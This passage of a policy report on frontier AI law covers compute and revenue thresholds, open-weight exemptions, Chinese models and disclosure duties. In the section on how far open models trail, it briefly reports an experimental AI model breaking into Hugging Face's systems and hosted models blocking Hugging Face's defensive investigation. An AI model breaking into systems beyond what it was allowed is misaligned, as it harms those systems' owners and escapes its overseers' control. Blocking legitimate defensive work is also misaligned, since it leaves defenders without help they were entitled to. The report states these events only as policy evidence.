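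The FRONTIER Act would be much harder on Alder. Its transparency and reporting section sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for every tier, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Forty days at the maximum would equal Alder's annual revenue. If Alder kept earning $40 million a year, it would also pass the $50 million line in a little over three months, and would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Its annual revenue would have to grow more than twelvefold to reach California's top tier. The federal bill has more tiers than the state laws, but a well-funded start-up would move up much sooner under it.

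### Revenue, spending or compute

Appenzeller and Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups that such rules would burden. They argue for a revenue threshold because start-ups and large companies do the same thing when they build models, so a threshold based on development won't separate them. A start-up raises $100 million because it needs to spend that much on training to compete. Treating it as a large company because of that spending would put it further behind. Revenue comes later, once customers want the product, and a company with enough of it can pay for lawyers and auditors.

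A revenue threshold can be too low. One Colorado proposal set the threshold at $5 million, which would still have covered many start-ups, while a Texas proposal set it at $100 billion. California, New York and Illinois chose $500 million, but nobody seems to have a formula for where in that range the threshold should be.

The a16z argument helps identify which developers can afford to comply, but it does little to identify which are dangerous. Appenzeller and Perault object that compute and training costs are "input proxies" for the harms that regulation should prevent, but revenue is an even more distant proxy. Revenue also understates what a company can afford if, like Alder, it runs on investors' money.

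Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would base regulation mainly on the company rather than on which models pass a threshold. As an illustrative trigger, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. The law could also cover risks that don't belong to any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

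This trigger nearly reverses the state laws' results for the invented companies. Alder would be covered if it spent slightly more than a third of its $3 billion in the last year. Birch might also be covered, depending on its budget. Cedar, which is in the top tier in California, would probably be exempt because its spending averages about $670 million a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research among several legal entities so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers, an attempt would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies. They think the largest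 developers would still need special oversight, which seems right but doesn't address how to regulate the others.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, give the best defence of compute thresholds in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, which they wrote in a personal capacity to a California policy group. They argue that a good threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute currently meets these criteria best. Models with more training generally have more advanced capabilities. Developers usually know whether they are above the threshold, because training runs often differ by factors of ten. Compute is also hard to fake. Arnold and Bernardo admit that any number is somewhat arbitrary, as is setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66.

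However, they would use compute only as a first filter, then test models above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, which track risk more closely than compute does. They also suggest giving smaller developers lighter duties and letting developers obtain an exemption for a model that has proved harmless after months of use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have good reason not to make dangerous capabilities the initial trigger, since doing so would give companies an incentive not to look for them. Using compute to decide which models to test avoids most of this problem, because a developer can't escape the test by not knowing what its model can do, but it still exempts every model below the compute threshold.

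The state laws already combine compute with revenue, but a company falls into their top tier, as in the FRONTIER Act's, only if it meets every condition. Alder's low revenue keeps it out of the top tier, and Birch's low compute exempts it from the law entirely. A state could bring Alder into the top tier by including companies above the compute line that have either $500 million in revenue or, say, $1 billion in recent AI spending. A start-up with ten employees would still be exempt, while a company that can spend $3 billion on AI would have to publish a safety framework. That seems a better balance than using revenue alone, unless the duties turn out to be far more expensive than expected.

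### Capable models below the line

Governor Gavin Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message of September 2024, he warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a model and applied strict standards to even the model's most basic functions.

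A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. This may be consistent with his earlier objection, because SB 53 requires much less, and a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. But the gap he complained about remains. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation.

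How soon that happens depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each operation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

At the central estimate, the compute needed to match a given 10^26 model halves three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The slow end of the range gives about 3 × 10^25, and the fast end about 3.6 × 10^24. At $2 per chip-hour, 1.25 × 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. Birch could match the original 10^26 model with its 8 × 10^25 operations after less than three months of progress. Even a model below the EU's threshold could match it after a little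 over two years.

These figures are only a rough guide, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they can help with a cyberattack, and the pace of progress may have changed since 2023. A fixed compute threshold will still eventually miss models with abilities that once required a frontier laboratory, and the main uncertainty is when.

Whether this matters much depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the main danger comes from a model being more capable than all others, for example because it can find software flaws that no defender's model can, the threshold still covers the right models, because the leading ones will remain above it. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a pathogen, a model is just as dangerous two years later, when a small company can afford to train it. Better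 defences may help, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect defenders to make heavy use of frontier models. But it would be strange to require safety reports on the first model that can help make a pathogen and not on later models that can do the same.

Developers can also now get better results by using more computation after training. Around the time of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, which tends to do better the longer it reasons. A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, so relying on it can lead regulators to underestimate what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that the smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, although it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also worried about systems in which hundreds of small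 models work on a task together, because each model could be far below the threshold.

The US definitions partly address this problem by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, but they don't count the computation used to answer questions. The EU's threshold is also based on training computation, and Caputo thought officials would have to stretch the wording quite far to include reasoning. Arnold and Bernardo reply that, given the same reasoning time, a model with more training still tends to perform better. If so, training compute still ranks models reasonably well, but the threshold is too high.

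Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, is a harder problem because the smaller model picks up much of the large model's ability without repeating its training. The original RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models if their training computation cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra notes. This would not have burdened a small start-up, because a developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total to count as large. The amended definition contains no provision for distilled models.

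SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a safety framework for its frontier models. A small distilled model isn't a frontier model, so it can fall outside parts of the law even when the company that made it is in the top tier. Regulating the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would fix this without adding any burden on newcomers.

A compute threshold can also become too broad while still missing dangerous models. Only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will probably be ordinary products by then. The states' revenue threshold is most useful here, because it would spare the smaller developers of these models the heaviest duties. Without it, a law meant for about five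 companies could cover dozens that have no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier.

### Companies that stay small on purpose

A company that benefits from an exemption may try to keep it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm has to set up a works council and plan for its workers' welfare before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure the effects of this threshold.

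In most economies the number of firms falls smoothly as their size increases. France had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above, and too few larger firms as well. Garicano and colleagues modelled how large each firm would choose to be without the rules that start at 50 employees, then used the difference to estimate how expensive the rules were. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages didn't fall enough to offset the cost. If wages could adjust freely, the loss would be 1.3%. Small firms gained from the rules, and workers lost the most.

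Something similar happened in American securities law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls, but regulators repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies that had a reason to stay below the threshold with companies that didn't. The first group invested less, paid more cash to their shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of this would help keep the value of their outside shares down.

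These studies show that companies respond to thresholds, but a frontier developer's incentives are different. Suppose California's top tier costs a company $5 million a year, and the company makes a 10% profit on additional sales. It would be better off staying at the $500 million revenue threshold than growing to anything less than $550 million, the point at which the extra profit covers compliance. A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow through this range in about seven weeks, so it would be foolish to stop. French firms had more reason to stay small, because their costs kept rising with each additional employee, whereas much of a frontier law's cost is fixed. They were also presumably not doubling in size every year.

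Avoidance seems much more likely at the compute threshold. A developer planning a run slightly above 10^26 operations could escape the law entirely by cutting the run by 10%. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithmic progress would make up for the lost compute in only about five weeks. A company that needs 10^27 operations to compete with the leaders couldn't do this, so the likely result is a cluster of models just below the threshold from companies some way behind. The public would lose the reports on those models, but competition would hardly suffer.

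A company could also try to split itself up to stay below a threshold. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, including any company that directly or indirectly controls the developer or is controlled by it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading, a subsidiary that the developer owned directly would not count. A judge might well reject that reading, but it would be better for Congress to cover direct control explicitly.

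### Who may move the line

Efficiency gains and cheaper computing will eventually make any fixed threshold wrong, so it matters who can change it. Arnold and Bernardo say updating may be the most important element of an AI policy, and warn that legislators tend to leave it out unless someone insists.

The three state laws mostly rely on advice to keep their thresholds up to date. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature then decides. New York's new AI office may include recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028. It can also write rules to implement the act, but the text gives it no explicit power to change the thresholds. The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's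 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a state agency to report on possible updates from 2029. If these legislatures do nothing, the thresholds stay at 10^26 and $500 million.

The EU gives its officials more power over which models are covered. According to Caputo, the AI Act requires the Commission to update its coverage rules as the technology changes, and officials can separately decide to cover a model that falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. This better protects the public from a small but unusually dangerous model, but it also leaves a newcomer less certain that staying below the threshold will exempt it.

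Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted", and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as a way to keep the thresholds focused on the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

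The bill lets the official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It tells the official to take algorithmic efficiency into account, but better efficiency lets developers build dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a pathogen, the official could not bring it under the law by regulation and would have to wait for Congress.

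There are reasonable arguments for the restriction. If officials could lower the threshold, they could extend a law written for five companies to five hundred, and start-ups couldn't count on remaining exempt. A power that can only exempt more companies looks safe to anyone mainly worried about entrenchment.

But large developers would also benefit from the official's power to raise the thresholds. A company with $6 billion in revenue over three years has a strong incentive to argue that the very large tier should begin at $10 billion, and the official could grant the request by regulation. The bill requires each threshold to match the companies that present catastrophic risk, so a court might stop an obviously unjustified increase. Even so, companies seeking less regulation need to persuade only one official. That official could later reverse a mistaken increase, but lowering a threshold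 below the statute's original figure would take an Act of Congress.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest a way to let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold while limiting its discretion. The law can state its purpose, for instance that an update may cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. It can also set a fixed timetable for reviews and specify the evidence officials must consider. Congress could add a minimum threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and leave the revenue and spending tiers unchanged, so that a small company newly above the compute threshold would have only the lightest duties. Newcomers would lose some certainty, but the 180-day delay already in the bill would give them time to prepare.

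Without such a power, the states would find it hard to fill the gap themselves, because the FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic frontier risks. If a small model became dangerous, California might have enough evidence to justify lowering its own threshold but lack the authority to do so.

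## Exemptions for open-weight models

Thresholds exempt small developers and developers of small models. Drafters can also exempt models whose weights anyone may download, however large the developer. The case for this exemption is that open models give start-ups something to build on besides an incumbent's product. One objection is that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

### Open weights, open source and size

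A company that downloads an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own work, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires a free licence and other components, such as the training code. Many models that people call open source are only open-weight.

The distinction has legal consequences in the EU. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the AI Act doesn't define open source, which leaves the European Commission some freedom to interpret it. The closest substitute is a passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, about licences that let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models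 mean for you*, a licence doesn't qualify as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies to get a further licence once they pass a certain number of users.

Whether a model is open-weight doesn't depend on the size of its developer. Google and Alibaba both release open-weight models, while a start-up with ten employees may keep its only model on its own servers. An exemption for open-weight models would help Google with some of its models and do nothing for that start-up. An exemption for small companies would help the start-up but not Google.

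### What the EU exemption lifts

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts a developer from the first two if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that such a developer may not need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

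The exemption is modest and fairly logical. Someone who can download a model and read about its architecture has less need of a separate description of it. But they can't learn much from the weights about what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone.

The exemption ends once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept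 the argument.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, in the preamble, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a model that presents a systemic risk. This seems right, because publishing a model's architecture does not show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, and if it can, publication makes the problem worse.

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least about 10^23 operations, so the exemption mainly covers models between 10^23 and 10^25. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, training such a model costs roughly $56,000 to $5.6 million. That range includes many universities and start-ups but no frontier developers.

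### American laws and the start-up that fine-tunes

American frontier AI laws have no separate exemption for open-weight models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois base coverage on compute and revenue, so a developer has the same duties whether or not it publishes its weights. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach, although the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives addresses open release in a few places.

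A large developer's safety framework must cover the security of "nonpublic model weights", which helps open developers because they have no duty to guard weights they have released to the public. The Commission's description of the EU security duty has no such limit, though it is hard to see how a developer could prevent the theft of weights that anyone can download for free.

Another provision applies when a developer publishes the weights of a model it has been hosting. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a change in deployment significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a new report before or at the same time as the release. Some releases might not need a new assessment, for instance if the model is already far behind the frontier, and the Under Secretary would have 180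 days after enactment to write the criteria. Requiring a new assessment makes sense because publishing the weights changes what outsiders can do with a model more than almost any new feature would.

The compute count is a bigger problem. Like SB 53's, it includes any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A hypothetical start-up with eight employees, Dogwood, might download an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, fine-tune it with another 10^22 to process insurance claims, and sell the result. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $5,600.

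On a broad reading of the definition, Dogwood has trained a frontier model. Training the model it sells took slightly over 3 × 10^26 operations in total, and the definition doesn't require one company to have done all the training. Dogwood would then be a frontier developer in the lowest tier, and would have to publish a report on the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A single day's violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, about 180 times the cost of the fine-tuning.

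The bill can also be read narrowly. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which suggests that the company must have used that much itself. Dogwood used a ten-thousandth of that amount. The drafters probably intended the narrow reading, since the broad one could turn thousands of small businesses into frontier developers under a bill written for a handful. But Dogwood's lawyer can't be sure. Dogwood may not be able to find out how much computation the original model took, because the bill doesn't require developers to publish that figure.

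The EU has a clearer rule. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. For Dogwood, the threshold would be 10^26 operations, ten thousand times what it used.

But the narrow reading of the FRONTIER Act would leave its own gap. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. If Dogwood has never dealt with the original developer,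 it could apparently keep selling its version. The Secretary couldn't issue a separate order against Dogwood either, because only frontier developers can receive one.

Congress could solve both problems by basing reporting requirements on the computation a company itself uses, while letting emergency orders apply to anyone who distributes a version of a suspended model. Small companies would avoid the paperwork, and they would lose very little unless a model they had built on turned out to be extremely dangerous.

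### Duties that only a host can perform

Many safety proposals assume that a developer runs its model on its own servers. Such a developer can monitor what people ask, close the account of someone who wants help with a weapon, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this. If the law requires these controls, a developer can comply only by not publishing the weights. In September 2026 a second Townhall column argued that AI regulation could make open-source development "effectively impossible" because open source depends on having no central gatekeeper.

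California's SB 1047 is the best example of a bill whose shutdown requirement raised a problem for open-weight models. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to have the capability to shut it down fully and protections against misuse and "unsafe modifications". The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls, which excluded copies on other people's machines. Without that limit, the duty, read literally, would have been impossible to meet for a model that others had widely copied.

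The bill's clause on release is harder to defend against the complaint. According to Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, a page on the senator who wrote the bill, it barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Derivatives included other people's fine-tuned versions. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a fine-tuned version stopped being a derivative only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly $17 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour. A developer thinking of publishing its weights would therefore have had to consider what a stranger with several million dollars might turn the model into.

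As thezvi describes the bill, the attorney general could seek fines only if a developer had failed to take reasonable care and the violation had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise the state could only ask a court for an order. The bill did not demand certainty, but nobody can test every version of an open-weight model that others might make, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a company not to publish the weights. The developer of a hosted model would have faced much less uncertainty under the same wording, because it can correct the model after release.

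Opponents of an exemption reply that open release is more dangerous when a model has dangerous abilities, and that the law should reflect this. The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs filters on its servers that check what goes in and out. When the weights are released, the filters aren't included, and anyone who has the weights can train out the refusals using a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the model. If the developer later discovers that the model can help make a pathogen, it can take down its own copy but can't recall the ones others have downloaded.

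Supporters and opponents of exemptions are both right about the facts, and their disagreement is easier to resolve if each duty is considered separately. A developer of open-weight models can test a model before release, publish the results, and secure the weights until then. It should have to do all three, arguably more thoroughly than a company that can fix its mistakes after release. But it can't monitor users or withdraw the model once the weights are public. The law needn't require those controls for a model that is safe without them. If a model is safe only with them, a rule that prevents publication of its weights is working as intended, even though it amounts to a ban for that model.

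Critics have a good argument against vague rules and low thresholds, but not against every rule that open developers would find harder to meet. Safety testing is the worst requirement to exempt open-weight models from, because developers can't withdraw the weights if a test after release finds a danger.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of an exemption also depends on how capable open models are. In general use, they seem fairly close to closed models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes Chinese open models as cheaper than American ones and nearly as capable. A Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, more cautiously describes them as performing well enough to be gaining ground with US companies.

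The gap is much larger in cybersecurity. Even recent open models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trail the leading Western models by a wide margin on cyber benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. These are press summaries rather than a single test of both abilities, so they can't establish how many months the open models lag.

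The cyber gap supports exempting today's open models. If defenders can use a better model than attackers can download, they may be able to find and fix software flaws first. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's experimental model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work. It used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead, as the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts. This is only one incident, but it shows that controls on users can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

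However, such a gap is only a delay, and the small gap in general ability suggests it may not last long in cybersecurity either. By then defenders should have better tools, so the delay may be enough. The delay is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where a model's danger doesn't depend on being more capable than other models. A closed model's developer can at least watch for people trying to make such weapons.

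Regulators could therefore reasonably judge an open model partly by what it adds to the models people can already download. The FRONTIER Act may have this effect by accident. Its definition of catastrophic risk counts help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". Once one open model provides that help, the developer of the next could use this wording as a loophole and argue that its own model adds nothing. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because a separate exclusion covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", but the weapons clause has no such limit.

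### Large companies that give models away

An exemption for open-weight models can help newcomers that publish their own models, and the larger number that, like Dogwood, build on models others have published. In July 2026 Y Combinator, a start-up investor and training programme, wrote a letter with 178 other founders and companies opposing limits on models available abroad. The letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products. These founders aren't representative of all start-ups, and Y Combinator has a stake in the result, but the figure suggests that many start-ups depend on open-weight models.

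Large companies also benefit. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published a letter arguing that open-weight models strengthen competition and spread the gains of AI more widely. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services. According to The Decoder, many backers of an open letter against regulating open-weight models also want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. The groups lobbying for open-weight models are therefore rather different from those lobbying for small companies, though this doesn't make the argument about competition wrong.

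A company with other income can afford to give its model away, but a start-up whose model is its only product usually can't. The EU's conditions for the exemption add to this disadvantage. The licence must allow use "without monetisation" and can't require the largest users to obtain a separate licence. A start-up that published its weights and charged only its biggest customers would therefore lose the exemption, while a cloud company could charge nothing for the model and earn the money back by running it for customers.

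The EU exemption gives open-weight developers only a small advantage because it removes little more than paperwork. A full exemption for open frontier models would be worth far more, and it could entrench incumbents even though it was meant to prevent that. Suppose a large cloud company and a start-up each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the start-up keeps its weights private because it needs the revenue. Under a full exemption, the cloud company could publish its model without testing for catastrophic risk, while the start-up would have to write a safety framework and pay auditors.

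Any relief for frontier developers should therefore depend on their revenue or spending, as the existing tiers do, and not on whether they publish their models' weights. Most newcomers need continued access to published frontier models and a clear rule that fine-tuning one doesn't make them frontier developers, but they don't need the companies that publish those models to be exempt.

### The dispute over Chinese models

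The main American dispute over open models in 2026 was about where the models came from. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules. According to The Decoder's summary of an Axios report, the release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes then helped the supporters of restrictions. The options included putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models.

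In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen it through distillation. Other critics of China fear that American businesses will become dependent on its models, or that the models contain hidden flaws. Running a downloaded model on American servers addresses some worries about data, but the weights themselves could still be flawed.

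The Y Combinator letter warned that cutting off these models would "entrench incumbents", raising start-ups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access to the whole market. The Atlantic Council raised a practical difficulty that would affect a company like Dogwood. If the government banned a Chinese model, it would also have to decide what to do about a version that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

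Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit most obviously from restrictions, since cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the open letter against regulating open-weight models. OpenAI could consistently support open models in general and oppose Chinese ones on security grounds, but it would also gain commercially from that combination, which is a reason to ask for good evidence of the security risk.

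A government could do much of this without a ban. Dean Ball, who was by then a strategist at OpenAI and whose earlier work on private governance supported outside verification, predicted that officials would rely on warnings and soft guidelines: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He thought officials would avoid scaring the big cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less reliable hosts. The pressure falls on customers, as it did on those of small website vendors after the GDPR, so an exemption for small or open developers can't prevent it.

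In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promotion gives start-ups another model to use. By November, Reuters reported, US officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies, but were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. The rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb said that it used only a few Chinese models, all open-source and run through approved American providers. A website notice would cost almost nothing to post, and the officials behind the plan were counting on embarrassment to discourage companies from using Chinese models.

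## Disclosure duties instead of licences

Thresholds and exemptions determine which companies a frontier AI law covers. Drafters have also tried to reduce the burden on covered companies, mainly by requiring them to publish information instead of getting permission. A developer that only has to publish a report can release its model the same day, which removes most of the advantage that a permission requirement would give incumbents. But the developer can also accurately report poor safeguards, release the model anyway and still comply with the law.

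### From publishing to permission

A disclosure duty lets the state punish a developer for silence or lies but not delay its model, whereas a licence requires the developer to wait for permission. Registration and minimum safety standards fall between the two. Developers subject to registration must put their names and other details on an official list before they operate. A minimum safety standard sets the level of safety developers must meet, and the state can act against those that fall short.

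| Instrument | If the government does nothing | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The model goes ahead | Never on safety grounds |
| Registration | The model goes ahead once the developer has filed | Only if the developer hasn't filed |
| Minimum safety standard | The model goes ahead | When officials can show that it falls below the standard |
| Licence | The model waits | Whenever officials refuse or withdraw permission |

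The middle column matters most to a newcomer. An understaffed or nervous licensing agency can keep a model off the market without making a decision. Under the other three instruments, an agency's delay does not hold up the developer.

A registration requirement can be worded like a licence. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill does not authorize officials to reject it on safety grounds. A developer that fails to file would owe $10,000 a day. Congress could later turn the register into a licence by adding one condition, such as passing a safety test, though it could also write a licensing law from scratch.

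### The 2023 case for licensing

The argument for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* rests on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. A model in wide use is hard to control, because people find ways around its safeguards. Models also spread quickly, so a government can't easily undo a release. If all three are true, a fine after the harm comes too late, and officials need to examine the model before its release.

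Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary certification would be enough. They suggested either a supervisor that could find and punish violations, or a regime for "licensing the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. Licensing deployment is much easier than licensing development, because the agency can examine a finished model instead of judging one that hasn't been trained yet. Anderljung and colleagues counted risk assessments before training among the practices that were still "nascent".

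*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha and co-authors, questioned whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically or institutionally feasible. Licensing seems the most demanding of the four. An agency needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, staff who can run it, and a standard clear enough to defend in court. Without these, the agency would have nearly as much discretion as the Civil Aeronautics Board. A wrongful refusal could also put a start-up out of business, whereas a developer can quickly correct a bad transparency report.

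This objection is weaker when the danger is narrow and the test is good. If a controlled trial showed that non-experts could make a pathogen with a model's help but not without it, an official could refuse a licence without a general theory of AI safety. The objection also weakens as testing improves. It is a good reason not to require licences for frontier models in general, but a much weaker reason not to require them for a few dangers that officials can measure.

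### What SB 53 makes a developer publish and report

California chose disclosure in SB 53. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

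The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels that would signal danger, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Internal use is included because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must do it | Who receives it | When |
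|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified frontier model comes out |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public | In the same report |
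| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

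The basic report has to include only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most companies would put nearly all of this in a product announcement. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, also satisfies the law if it contains the same information. Alder, the invented start-up with $40 million in revenue, could write its report in a day.

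A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the type of omission and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, though an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation.

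Outsiders can rarely tell whether a safety report is true, so SB 53 relies partly on employees. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who, with reasonable cause, report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions may well matter more than the public reports, and they cost a newcomer almost nothing.

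Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The largest companies have more to fear from the publicity than from the fine. The FRONTIER Act's penalties are daily, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

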